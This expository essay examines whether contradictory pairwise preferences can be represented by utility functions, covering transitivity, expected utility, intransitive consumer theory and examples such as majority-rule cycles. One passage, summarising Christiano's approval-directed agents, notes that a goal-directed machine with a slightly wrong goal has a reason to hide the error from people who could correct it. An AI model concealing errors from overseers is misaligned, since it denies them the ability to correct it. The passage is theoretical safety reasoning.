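# Approval Relations and Utility Functions: Can Contradictory Preferences Be Made Coherent?

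## Pairwise approvals, orderings and utility functions

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, a committee or a computer program, should choose given its aims. Decision theorists commonly describe those aims in two ways. A utility function gives every option a number, with higher numbers for better options. A list of comparisons, here called an approval relation, records which option the agent approves over the other in each pair, such as tea over coffee and coffee over water.

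According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), most economists once took people to be pursuing pleasure, so that preferring X to Y just meant getting more pleasure from X. Around the turn of the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should make do with comparisons. Since then, theorists have mostly treated comparisons as basic and constructed utility functions from them where possible. If an agent approves A over B, B over C and C over A, no assignment of numbers agrees with all three approvals, even though each is clear.

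"Approval relation" is not a standard term. Economists say "preference relation", and some reserve it for preferences that meet certain conditions. *Theory of Choice*, a chapter of microeconomics lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, defines the term in a way that excludes circular preferences. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a study of the choices that language models make, uses it more loosely, for any record of which outcomes an entity prefers. In writing on AI, "approval" first referred to a rating of a single action, made without comparing it to another. Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an essay by the researcher Paul Christiano, describes a machine that takes whichever action it expects a human overseer to rate highest.

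### The relation as a graph

The other notions are easiest to define from "at least as good as", written A ≽ B. The agent strictly approves A over B, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. It is indifferent between them, written A ~ B, when both hold. If neither holds, the two options are incomparable for that agent.

A directed graph can show all four cases. It has a dot for each option and an arrow from A to B whenever A ≽ B. A single arrow between two dots means strict approval, arrows in both directions mean indifference, and no arrow means the two options are incomparable. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, an online essay on repairing contradictory preferences, uses these graphs because they can depict any pattern of approvals, sensible or not.

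A graph of approvals is an ordering if it is complete and transitive. Completeness requires at least one arrow between every pair of options. Transitivity requires that whenever A ≽ B and B ≽ C, also A ≽ C. A cycle is a path of strict approvals that leads back to where it began, and any cycle breaks transitivity. But transitivity can also fail without a cycle. For example, someone might find walks of 20 and 22 minutes equally acceptable, and likewise 22 and 24, but still prefer 20 to 24.

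Indifference and incomparability are easy to confuse because in both cases the agent ranks neither option above the other. Slightly improving one option can distinguish them. Suppose a woman has offers of a teaching job and a nursing job, and the school then raises its salary offer a little. If she was indifferent before the raise, transitivity requires her to prefer the teaching job now, because it is better than the original teaching job, which was exactly as good as nursing. If she found the two jobs incomparable, she may still find them so after the raise.

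The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* distinguishes three kinds of gap. Some have a single right answer, which the agent would reach with more thought or information, some could be settled in several ways, and some can't be settled at all. An example of the last kind is a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. According to the entry, many philosophers, though not all, think such a person is making no mistake, because rationality constrains the judgements an agent has but doesn't require it to have any. Most decision theorists do make a weaker demand, that the agent could fill its gaps without violating transitivity or any other requirement of rationality. An agent with a gap can meet this demand, but an agent with a cycle can't, because adding judgements never removes the ones that form the cycle.

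### When a utility function exists

A utility function u reproduces an approval relation if u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. For finitely many options, such a function exists if and only if the relation is complete and transitive. The proof is short and relies mainly on counting, which MIT OpenCourseWare gives as a hint.

Suppose first that the relation is complete and transitive. Let u(x) be the number of options that x is at least as good as, counting x itself. If x ≽ y, then by transitivity every option counted in u(y) is also counted in u(x), so u(x) ≥ u(y). If x ≽ y fails, then y ≽ x by completeness, so u(y) ≥ u(x) by the same reasoning. This inequality is strict because y is counted in u(y) but not in u(x). So u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y.

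Now suppose that some u reproduces the relation. The relation is complete because, of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other. It is also transitive, because "at least as large as" is transitive for numbers.

This is a demanding condition. Four options make six pairs, and each pair can be in any of four states (an arrow one way, an arrow the other way, both, or none). Assuming each option is as good as itself, this gives 4⁶ = 4,096 possible graphs, of which only 75 are complete and transitive.

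The counting argument shows that a utility function can represent any complete and transitive relation on a finite set. The Stanford entry on preferences states the opposite at one point, citing a lexicographic ordering, which ranks options by one feature and uses a second only to break ties. But such an ordering can lack a utility function only when there are infinitely many options, such as all the points of a plane. For infinite sets of that size, theorists usually add a continuity condition, roughly that a preference that holds all along a sequence of options still holds at its limit.

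Some data record only strict approvals. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) gives the matching version of the theorem, under which a utility function exists on a finite set exactly when strict approval is asymmetric (never both A over B and B over A) and negatively transitive (if A is not approved over B, nor B over C, then A is not approved over C). This version treats a pair with no strict approval either way as a tie, so an agent with missing verdicts can violate negative transitivity. For example, the woman with the job offers does not approve the better-paid teaching job over nursing, or nursing over the original teaching job, but she does approve the better-paid teaching job over the original one.

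Only the order of the numbers in such a function matters, so economists call the function ordinal. If 3, 2 and 1 represent an agent's ranking of A, B and C, then so do 1,000, 2 and −7, since any transformation that preserves the order represents the ranking equally well. The equal gaps between 3, 2 and 1 therefore don't show that the agent cares as much about getting A instead of B as about getting B instead of C.

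Whatever a cycle costs an agent in practice (the usual worry is a money pump, a series of trades, each of which the agent approves, that returns it to its starting point with less money), the arithmetic against it is short. To match A over B, B over C and C over A, a utility function would need

u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A),

and so u(A) would have to be greater than itself.

Gaps and peculiar indifferences do less harm than cycles. If a relation over finitely many options has no cycles, some option must have nothing strictly approved over it. Otherwise one could always move from an option to a better one, and would eventually return to an earlier option, completing a cycle. We can give that option the highest number, set it aside, and repeat with the rest. The resulting numbers agree with every strict approval the agent has, but they don't fully reproduce the relation, because they also rank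 pairs that the agent found equal or could not compare. If the relation has a cycle, any assignment of numbers contradicts at least one strict approval.

### Lotteries and the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms

An ordinal utility function is enough for choosing among certain outcomes, but not among risky ones. Suppose the agent ranks A over B over C and must choose between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C. With utilities of 3, 2 and 1, the coin toss averages 2, the same as B. With utilities of 10, 2 and 1, which express the same ranking, it averages 5.5, well above B. To tell which utilities are right, one has to ask the agent about gambles as well.

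John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in their *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* of 1944, worked out what such answers must be like for averages to make sense. Their objects of choice are lotteries, options that yield various outcomes with stated probabilities; a sure outcome is a lottery with probability 1 on one result. In modern form the theory has four axioms, where L, M and N are any lotteries:

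- Completeness: L ≽ M or M ≽ L.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, there is a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between M and a gamble that gives L with probability p and N otherwise.
- Independence: L ≽ M exactly when, for every N and every p above 0 and up to 1, a gamble giving L with probability p and N otherwise is at least as good as one giving M with probability p and N otherwise.

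An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on outcomes, called an expected-utility function, whose probability-weighted averages rank all the lotteries as the agent does. Continuity provides a way to measure this function. If u(A) is set at 1 and u(C) at 0, then u(B) is the probability of A in the gamble between A and C that the agent finds exactly as good as B. For example, if that gamble gives A with probability 0.7, then u(B) is 0.7.

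The last two axioms therefore make the sizes of utility differences comparable. One can still choose the zero point and the unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but nothing else. In the case just described, moving from C to B raises utility by 0.7 and moving from B to A raises it by 0.3, and this ratio of 7 to 3 is the same on every permitted scale.

Much depends on the independence condition, which does not appear explicitly in von Neumann and Morgenstern's book. Fishburn and Wakker explain in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (1995) that the book applies probabilities to whole classes of equally good lotteries instead of to single lotteries. This implicitly assumes that replacing a lottery inside a larger gamble with an equally good one does not change the value of the whole gamble. Jacob Marschak and John Nash first published the condition in 1950, in the same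 issue of a journal. Norman Dalkey had worked out in 1949 how the book relied on it, but hardly anyone noticed his work.

The usual argument for the independence axiom is that the prizes in a lottery exclude one another. The value of a bundle of goods can depend on how its parts fit together. For example, a left shoe is worth more to someone who also has the right one. But a gamble between a left shoe and a right shoe never delivers both, so the possibility of winning one seems to give no reason to value the other differently. Many people still violate the axiom in well-known experiments that Fishburn and Wakker mention, and critics of expected utility have mostly focused on it.

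Continuity and independence constrain only choices that involve chance. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* points out that, among sure options, an agent can therefore break only the other two axioms, completeness and transitivity. A cycle of preferences among three sure options is enough to rule out an expected-utility function, however sensibly the agent chooses between gambles.

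### Four options and sixty answers

Real agents do not always give the same answer twice, so researchers often repeat a question and count the answers. Mazeika and colleagues show a language model two described outcomes, require a one-letter answer, then swap the order and ask again. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports a similar procedure for every possible pair in a set of items, with the wording varied as well. These forced choices do not allow "equally good" or "I can't say" as answers, so an even split may indicate either.

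Suppose an agent faces four options, A, B, C and D, and answers ten times about each pair. The margin is the number of approvals minus disapprovals.

| Comparison | Approvals | Disapprovals | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| B over C | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| C over A | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| A over D | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B over D | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| C over D | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If every positive margin counts as a strict approval, the graph has six single arrows. The relation is complete but not transitive, since A beats B and B beats C while C beats A, so no utility function reproduces it. Of the four possible sets of three options, only A, B and C form a cycle. The other three sets include D and give transitive rankings with D at the bottom.

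The cycle also depends on a narrow result between C and A. If the agent had changed one answer about that pair, the answers would have split evenly and there would be no cycle. There would still be no utility function if the even split counts as indifference, because a utility function that ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C. If the agent had changed two answers about the pair, the whole relation would have been transitive.

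A consistent ranking on each occasion that changes between occasions cannot fully explain the counts. Any ranking of A, B and C can agree with at most two of the three approvals in the circle, so ten consistent rankings could produce at most 20 such approvals. The table has 8 + 7 + 6 = 21. However one sorts the thirty answers about these three options into ten rounds, with one answer per pair in each, at least one round contains the full circle.

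The margins record how consistently the agent approves one option over another, which may or may not match how much it cares. Someone offered 11 dollars or 10 will take the 11 every time, which gives a margin of 10 even though the difference is only one dollar. We can't tell from the sixty answers how the agent would choose between B for certain and a coin toss between A and D.

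## The case for describing goals by approvals between pairs

A list of four utilities is shorter than a table of sixty answers, and it can't be inconsistent. Those who still prefer pairwise approvals make four main arguments. They argue that comparisons are easier to give than scores, that real agents leave some pairs uncompared, that people have preferences about events they can think about rather than complete states of the world, and that economists have built a theory of markets that doesn't need transitivity. Some of these are arguments against utility functions but not for approvals.

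### Comparing instead of scoring

Christiano's essay on Arbital proposes approval-directed agents, which take whichever action they expect an overseer to rate highest. He calls the machine Arthur and the overseer Hugh. Hugh seldom has to rate anything, because Arthur predicts how Hugh would rate each action if he thought about it at length. A goal-directed machine instead picks actions for their consequences, including consequences Hugh could never foresee. If Arthur plays chess, it makes the moves Hugh would think good, even where a stronger player would see something better.

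Christiano accepts this limit because he expects mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur will act carelessly but won't work against him. By contrast, a machine with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from the people who could correct it. His later essay *Abstract approval-direction* adds that judging an action takes less knowledge than judging a whole future. If a diamond is in one of two boxes, Hugh can guide Arthur just by working out which box is more likely to hold it, given what Arthur knows. Neither of them needs a utility function over futures. But Hugh still gives every action a number, so the proposal only moves the numbers from outcomes to actions.

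Christiano has also argued that such numbers are hard to give. A rating of 0.7 means little unless Hugh knows what else Arthur could have done. The ratings must also reflect small improvements, or Arthur has no incentive to make them. And they must be consistent from one occasion to the next, because variation can hide those improvements. Suppose one draft of a letter deserves 0.71 and another 0.70, and Hugh's ratings vary randomly around these values with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the variations are independent and normally distributed, the better draft gets the higher rating only about 56 percent of the time. Hugh might spot the better draft at once if he had both in front of him.

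Christiano therefore suggests asking Hugh to compare pairs of actions, using a function C(a, a′) between −1 and 1. It is positive when Hugh judges a to be the better action, and C(a, a′) = −C(a′, a). If Hugh had a consistent rating V in mind, C(a, a′) could be V(a) − V(a′). If his comparisons form a cycle, such as preferring a to b, b to c, and c to a, Christiano would treat them as the payoffs of a two-player game and follow its equilibrium.

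A bare comparison leaves out how much better or worse an action is, and one of Christiano's examples shows why this matters. Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. It thinks the bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur crosses. Verdicts of "better" and "worse" lead to the same mistake, since the expected comparison favours crossing by 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Christiano suggests two remedies. The first is for Hugh to judge the action by what Arthur knew at the time, which works as well for comparisons as for ratings. The second is to penalise a disastrous crossing much more than needless caution. With comparisons, Hugh would have to disapprove of the disaster more than 99 times as strongly as he approves of a safe crossing. That would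 require him to judge strengths again, which brings back some of the difficulties of scoring.

The number of comparisons also grows quickly, because n options form n(n−1)/2 pairs. A hundred options form 4,950 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. If the agent's approvals are transitive, we can rank a thousand options with fewer than 10,000 comparisons by comparing each new option with the middle of the ranking so far, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. But this procedure assumes transitivity to fill in all the other verdicts, so it can never reveal a cycle.

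When a new option is added, a table of approvals also needs a new verdict for every old option, whereas a single score would rank the new option against all of them. Christiano would train a model on people's comparisons and let it predict which of two new outputs they would prefer. This saves work, but the model's predictions may be wrong.

### Pairs without a verdict

A utility function compares every option with every other. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) reviews evidence that people do not compare all options this way. The paper counts someone as preferring one option to another only if the attraction lasts for a reasonable time and survives irrelevant changes in how the options are presented.

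People often give different answers to the same question, but this alone doesn't refute completeness, because they could have a complete ranking and sometimes misreport it. Answers that change predictably with the way a question is asked are harder to explain as mistakes. In one study that Cailloux and Destercke describe, Amos Tversky and colleagues asked about two programmes for a polluted beach. One would clean it completely for $750,000 a year, the other partially for $250,000. When 104 people chose directly, 48 percent took the complete cleanup. Another 170 people saw the same problem with one figure missing and supplied the value that would make the programmes equally good. Someone who says that the partial cleanup would be just as good at $400,000, for example, must prefer it at $250,000. Only 12 percent of this group gave answers that favoured the complete cleanup.

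Random error would not produce such a large difference in one direction. If many people's verdicts depend on which of two reasonable questions we ask, they may have no settled preference between the programmes. Some psychologists keep the assumption of completeness by studying only one kind of question, such as direct choices. Cailloux and Destercke think this is less suitable for software that recommends things to people, because its designers can't control how people will encounter the options.

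An approval relation can leave a pair blank, but only if the questioner lets people decline to choose. A forced choice turns every gap into a preference or an even split, as in the table of sixty answers. Cailloux and Destercke mention two better methods. One lets people say outright that they can't compare two options. In the other, researchers infer a gap when someone would pay a small price to postpone the decision.

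Gaps can remain even when a person's standards are definite. Cailloux and Destercke give a rule for options scored on three criteria. An option counts as at least as good as another if it does at least as well on two of the three, unless it falls short by 2 or more on any one. Under this rule, neither of the options scored (0, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 0) counts as at least as good as the other. The first does better on only one criterion, and the second does better on two but falls short by 2 on the third.

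The same rule can also turn a cycle into gaps. Consider three options that score (2, 0, 1), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 2). If we only ask which option does better on two of the three criteria, the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. But each winner falls short by 2 on the remaining criterion, so the full rule cancels all three verdicts and leaves three gaps. Someone who follows the rule avoids contradiction but gets no guidance about which of the three to choose.

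Conflicts of this kind also arise in ethics, where more is at stake. Philosophers have proved several theorems that appear to show that no formal measure of what is good for a population can respect all our strong moral intuitions. A machine that maximises a single function must violate some of those intuitions. A partial ordering can leave the disputed cases unranked, though someone still has to decide what to do in them.

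In a recent essay, *On Goal-Models*, Richard Ngo makes a broader complaint, that utility functions are "global but shallow". They assign a number to every possible state of the world, so typical ones depend on simple features, such as quantities of goods or people's welfare. His alternative is a goal-model, a representation of how someone wants the world to be, which he calls "local but deep". An architect's idea of a great cathedral includes how all its parts fit together. She can use it to get from one sketch to the next, but perhaps not to score a mediocre cathedral or to weigh a chance of one cathedral against a chance of another. Ngo admits that the idea of a goal-model is not yet fully formed. He also thinks that people far from their goals have to compare plans, as when a school student who hopes to run a large company must choose between ways of getting there.

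This supports the case for approvals less than it may seem to. An approval relation need not be global, since it can leave out cathedrals the architect has never considered, but it is as shallow as a utility function. One reader of Ngo's essay likens both utility functions and preference orderings to a lookup table, which lists a program's outputs but not the steps that produce them. We can't tell from the architect's verdicts on four cathedrals why she gave them or what she would think of a fifth.

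### Events instead of worlds

Another dispute is about what kinds of things goals apply to. Abram Demski's essay *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* criticises a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a possible world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and a rational agent has a utility function that gives each world a number, which a computer could calculate to any desired accuracy. Someone who values beauty would then need a utility function that could identify beauty from a description of particles.

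As an alternative, Demski sketches a theory due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which agents value events. An event can be as vague as "she takes the nursing job". A world would be an event that settles every question, but the theory doesn't require any such event to exist. The values do have to fit together. If E₁ and E₂ exclude each other and together make up E, then

V(E) = [P(E₁)V(E₁) + P(E₂)V(E₂)] / P(E),

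where P is the agent's probability. Suppose the woman choosing between teaching and nursing thinks that, if she takes the nursing job, there is a 0.4 chance of night shifts. If she values nursing with night shifts at 2 and nursing without them at 7, she must value the nursing job at 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 7 = 5. She can divide these events further if she likes, but she never has to reach a complete world.

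Demski argues that this allows goals that reductive utility excludes. For example, you might have a button that you can press on any day. Pressing it is worth 10, whichever day you choose, and never pressing it is worth −10. A program that reads the world's history day by day can output 10 when it finds the press. If there is no press, it will keep searching forever and never output −10. The utility function is therefore uncomputable, although the goal is easy to understand.

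An agent that works with expectations can avoid the endless search. Suppose it gives a probability of 1/2 to never pressing the button, 1/4 to pressing it on the first day, 1/8 to the second day, and so on. The expected value at the start is 0. After three days without a press, the probability that it will ever press the button is 1/9, and the expected value is about −7.8. The agent can calculate these values without knowing whether it will ever press the button. Demski notes that such an agent would press the button immediately. He keeps such expectations in his own position but relies more on logical induction, a theory that lets an agent revise them in any way that doesn't make it too easy to exploit through bets.

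Vanessa Kosoy, in a review of the essay, agrees that tying goals to microscopic physics is a real problem, since an agent would have to revise its goals whenever its physics changed. But she thinks the Jeffrey-Bolker theory is only a hint of a solution. A complete one would have to specify the language in which the agent describes events and how its values change with new observations. She also thinks a solution could keep the utility function. As for the button, she doubts we need uncomputable utility functions, and gives an example in which expectations don't help. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the button goes down on day n if the program halts after n steps. Anyone can simulate this process day by day, but no algorithm can calculate the probability that the button ever goes down.

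Her example shows that replacing worlds with events doesn't by itself make an agent's values computable. It doesn't refute Demski's other point, that an agent can value events without first valuing worlds. Demski later conceded that he had combined separate claims into a false dichotomy, and that one could reject the claim about worlds without taking a view on computability.

Neither side's position settles whether to use pairwise approvals. The Jeffrey-Bolker theory still assigns a number to every event, and a ranking by number can't contain a cycle. The argument does support asking people about events they can describe, which is all a questionnaire can do anyway. But approvals between events depend on beliefs as well as aims. If the woman learns that the nursing job has no night shifts, she may reverse her approval of teaching over nursing without any change in what she cares about. Her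 recorded approvals would then be out of date, while a utility function over fully described outcomes would not.

### Demand without transitivity

Economists have the longest experience of working with circular preferences. Shafer (1974), in *The Nontransitive Consumer*, showed that a consistent theory of demand is possible for some consumers whose preferences are not transitive. He replaced the utility function with a function of two bundles of goods, k(x, y), which is positive when the consumer prefers x to y, negative when she prefers y, and zero when she is indifferent. It satisfies

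k(x, y) = −k(y, x),

a property that mathematicians call skew-symmetry. Ordinary utility is the special case in which k(x, y) = u(x) − u(y).

The margins in the table of sixty answers have this form, with k(A, B) = 6, k(B, C) = 4 and k(C, A) = 2. If they were differences in utility, they would add up to zero, because each u would appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, but they add up to 12. Margins pooled from many people have the same form. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) uses a table in which each entry is the probability that people prefer j to k minus the probability that they prefer k to j.

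For a finite list of options, such a function is easy to write down by assigning 1 to every approval, −1 to every disapproval and 0 to every tie, but this only restates the relation in numbers. Shafer's result is more substantial because his consumer chooses among infinitely many bundles. According to *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (Aguiar, Hjertstrand and colleagues, 2019), he proved that a continuous k exists for every continuous and complete preference relation on bundles. Economists can then find what the consumer buys by solving a maximisation problem, much as they would with a utility function.

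A skew-symmetric function ranks every pair of bundles or treats them as equally good, so it can represent cycles but not incomplete preferences. Someone who rejects utility functions because people leave some pairs uncompared therefore can't simply adopt Shafer's version. Aguiar and colleagues relax skew-symmetry to allow such pairs by letting k(x, y) and k(y, x) both be negative, which means that neither bundle is at least as good as the other.

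Shafer's consumer also can't be only slightly intransitive. Khan and Uyanık (2018), in *Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences*, study how assumptions about continuity can force preferences to be complete or transitive. *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (2021) reports their observation that in Shafer's model, if either strict preference or indifference is transitive, the whole relation is. The model therefore excludes people like the walker who prefers 20 minutes to 24 but finds 22 as good as either, since only their indifference is intransitive.

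### When there is no best option

Aguiar and colleagues discuss an example that shows both what pairwise functions can do and where they fail. There are three goods. A consumer spends 22 on each of three occasions, at different prices:

| Occasion | Prices | Bundle she buys | What the other two bundles would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1, 5) | X = (4, 1, 1) | Y 13, Z 25 |
| 2 | (5, 4, 1) | Y = (1, 4, 1) | Z 13, X 25 |
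| 3 | (1, 5, 4) | Z = (1, 1, 4) | X 13, Y 25 |

Suppose a shopper buys X when Y is cheaper, Y when Z is cheaper and Z when X is cheaper, so her revealed preferences form a cycle. No utility function that rises with the quantity of each good can explain this. But no two of her purchases contradict each other, because there is no pair of options where she bought each one when she could have had the other. Aguiar and colleagues prove that a suitable pairwise function can explain any finite set of purchases in which no two contradict each other.

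Supporters of the pairwise model also cite studies of household spending and laboratory choices in which people often violate the full consistency condition that utility functions require, but violate the pairwise condition less often. This is some evidence for the pairwise model, but less than it seems. The pairwise condition is weaker, and any set of purchases that violates it also violates the full condition, so it was bound to fit the data at least as well.

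Suppose the same consumer now has 22 to spend and each good costs 10/3, the average of its three earlier prices. She could have afforded any bundle in her new budget on at least one of the earlier occasions, but she bought X, Y or Z instead, so she considers the one she bought at least as good. X, Y and Z each cost only 20 now, so she could buy that earlier bundle, spend the remaining 2 on more goods, and do strictly better than the bundle we started with. This is true of every bundle she can afford, so she has no best one. The pairwise function therefore fits all her past purchases but can't predict what she will buy now.

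Economists have found conditions that prevent this. Aguiar and colleagues credit Shafer and Hugo Sonnenschein with showing that a consumer with complete, continuous preferences always has a best bundle if, whenever two bundles are better than a third, any blend of the two is also better than the third. No function that fits the three purchases above and rises with the quantity of each good can meet this condition.

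Andreu Mas-Colell went further in 1974 and dropped completeness as well. HET Website's *Incomplete and Intransitive Preferences* sets out the conditions, which apply to a closed and bounded set of options that contains all its own blends. The options better than any given option must also include all their blends, no option may be better than itself, and preferences must not jump. Then at least one option has nothing better than it. The proof, in a version by Shafer and Sonnenschein, runs as follows:

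1. Suppose that every option x had something better than it. Match each x with the options that beat it most clearly and with all blends of those.
2. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard result about such matchings, implies that some x would be matched with itself.
3. That x would be a blend of options better than x. By the first condition it would be better than itself, which the second condition forbids.

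Without the ban on jumps, an agent may have no best choice. HET Website describes an agent who chooses a number from 0 to 1 and always prefers larger numbers, except that he prefers 0 to 1. He has no best choice because he prefers a larger number to any number below 1, and prefers 0 to 1 itself. His preference for 0 over 1 disappears if we change either number slightly. The conditions rule out this kind of jump.

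Mas-Colell used this approach to show that a whole economy of such consumers can reach an equilibrium, in which prices balance supply and demand and no consumer prefers another bundle within her budget to the one she has. Others have proved the result in different ways, and Kim and Richter's *Nontransitive-Nontotal Consumer Theory* proves another existence theorem. Markets can therefore reach equilibrium without transitive preferences, but only for goods that people can divide and blend, because when preferences among three indivisible options form a cycle, there is always another option the consumer prefers.

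Some ordinary uses of utility are lost when preferences are intransitive. Economists measure what a price change is worth to a buyer by consumer surplus, an area beside her demand curve. *Consumer Surplus when Preferences are Intransitive* (Fountain, 1981) showed that one can calculate this area with or without transitivity. But Fountain explains that without transitivity the result is only a hypothetical compensation payment, and no longer expresses a change in utility in money terms or exactly what the buyer would pay.

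### Lotteries without independence

Peter Fishburn extended the pairwise function to lotteries. His function φ(p, q) compares two lotteries and is skew-symmetric and bilinear, hence the name SSB utility. Bilinear means that it averages over the probabilities on both sides:

φ(p, q) = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ qⱼ φ(i, j),

where pᵢ is the chance of outcome i in the first lottery and qⱼ the chance of outcome j in the second. As *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (2015) points out, the values for sure outcomes therefore determine everything else, and the theory needs neither transitivity nor the independence axiom. If we add independence, according to *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017), φ(p, q) becomes u(p) − u(q) and we are back to von Neumann and Morgenstern. Fishburn himself traces the formula to a 1961 work by Kreweras.

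Suppose for a moment that the margins in the table measured strength of preference. We could then work out how the agent would choose between B for certain and a coin toss between A and D:

½ φ(B, A) + ½ φ(B, D) = ½ × (−6) + ½ × 10 = 2.

The result is positive, so the agent would take B. But the margins only measure how consistently the agent answered. To find the true values, we would have to ask the agent about gambles. For example, if the agent is indifferent between B and a gamble that gives A with probability 0.8 and D otherwise, then 0.8 φ(A, B) must equal 0.2 φ(B, D), so φ(B, D) is four times φ(A, B).

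Lotteries also let an agent mix three options that cannot themselves be divided. With finitely many outcomes, there is always a lottery that the agent ranks at least as high as every other, even when preferences among the sure outcomes form a cycle. This does not settle whether anyone should want to keep the cycle. Fishburn thought that reasonable people sometimes have circular preferences that reflect their true feelings, and he acknowledged that most decision theorists disagreed.

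His theory also requires many more measurements to apply. For a hundred outcomes, SSB utility requires 4,949 separate measurements after we fix a unit, while expected utility requires 98 after we fix a unit and a zero point.

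## How approvals come to contradict one another

Fishburn's claim that circular preferences can reflect someone's true feelings is plausible for some cycles but not for others. Some come from a rule the agent applies carefully, while others come from a careless answer, a change of wording or the order of the options, and a table of approvals doesn't show which of these produced a given cycle.

### Several criteria decided by majority

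Approving whichever option wins on most criteria can produce a cycle, as it did for the options scored (2, 0, 1), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 2). These three flats form another, although each criterion on its own gives a clear ranking:

| | Rent | Commute | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Middle | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

A beats B on rent and size, B beats C on rent and commute, and C beats A on commute and size. The same kind of cycle can occur in elections, with voters in place of criteria. According to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Ramon Llull noticed this in the thirteenth century when he wrote about church elections, and the Marquis de Condorcet later made it precise. Kenneth May applied the idea to individuals in *Intransitivity, Utility, and the Aggregation of Preference Patterns* (1954). He asked students to choose between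 imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth, and some students' choices formed a cycle.

Such cycles can occur only when the three criteria all rank the flats in different orders, because two criteria that agree on the order outvote the third. If each criterion were equally likely to rank the flats in any of the six possible orders, independently of the others, only 12 of the 216 combinations would produce a cycle, or about 5.6 percent. The majority rule ignores how much better one flat is than another. Someone who instead gave each flat points for rent, commute and size and added them up could not have a cycle, because the totals would be a utility function.

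### Differences too small to notice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before. Someone who dislikes sugar can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups and finds them equally good, but prefers the first cup to the last. Her indifference is intransitive, like the walker's, but her preferences don't form a cycle.

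A small reward for each step can turn this pattern into a cycle. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Warren Quinn (1990), a man known as the self-torturer has a device in his body with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each setting is only negligibly more painful than the one before. Every week he can leave the device as it is or advance it by one setting and receive $10,000. He can never turn it back. Since he prefers the money each time, he approves setting 1 over setting 0, 2 over 1, and so on up to 1,000 over 999. By then he has $10 million but is in so much pain that he would gladly give up the money to return to 0, so he also approves 0 over 1,000, which completes a cycle of 1,001 settings.

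Someone might reply that he can detect the small differences indirectly. Suppose he can tell setting 50 from setting 0, but not setting 49 from setting 0. Then he has evidence that 50 is more painful than 49, although the two feel the same when he compares them directly. This might give him a reason to reconsider some of his approvals, but he still has the cycle until he does.

Unnoticed differences can also create a cycle without any payment. The Stanford entry takes an example from Schumm (1987) about three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. We can give the balls points for attractiveness:

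| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Box 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Box 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose a buyer notices only differences of two points. She prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, the only difference she sees between them. She likewise prefers box 2 to box 3 for its green ball and box 3 to box 1 for its blue one, so her preferences form a cycle. A buyer who noticed every difference and chose the box that was better on more colors would have the opposite cycle, since box 2 beats box 1 on green and blue. A buyer who added up the points would find all three boxes equally good.

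Amos Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, studied a related rule, which ignores small differences on an important criterion until they add up. Suppose someone choosing a flat goes by rent unless the commutes differ by at least 15 minutes, in which case she takes the shorter commute. She is offered four flats:

| Flat | Rent | Commute |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | 15 minutes |
| B | $980 | 20 minutes |
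| C | $960 | 25 minutes |
| D | $940 | 30 minutes |

She prefers B to A, C to B and D to C because each flat is $20 cheaper than the one before and the commute is only five minutes longer. But she prefers A to D because D's commute is 15 minutes longer. The rule saves effort when differences really are unimportant, and she may never notice the cycle if she only compares flats with similar commutes.

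### Changes of wording and order

An agent can also rank options consistently within every context and still produce a cycle when someone combines its answers from different contexts. Cailloux and Destercke describe a study in which Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two groups to choose between the same programmes against an epidemic that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read about lives saved and the other about deaths, and their preferences differed in a predictable way.

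Changes in wording can lead to a cycle. Suppose there is a safe programme S, a risky programme R, and a programme S⁻ that is like S but saves one person fewer. Someone who reads about lives saved might rank them S, S⁻, R, from best to worst. If he reads about deaths, he might rank them R, S, S⁻. Both rankings are transitive. But if a researcher asks him to compare S⁻ with R in terms of lives saved, and R with S in terms of deaths, he approves S⁻ over R and R over S. He also approves S over S⁻ under either wording, which completes the cycle. The researcher can remove it by using the same wording throughout, but that doesn't settle which ranking to believe.

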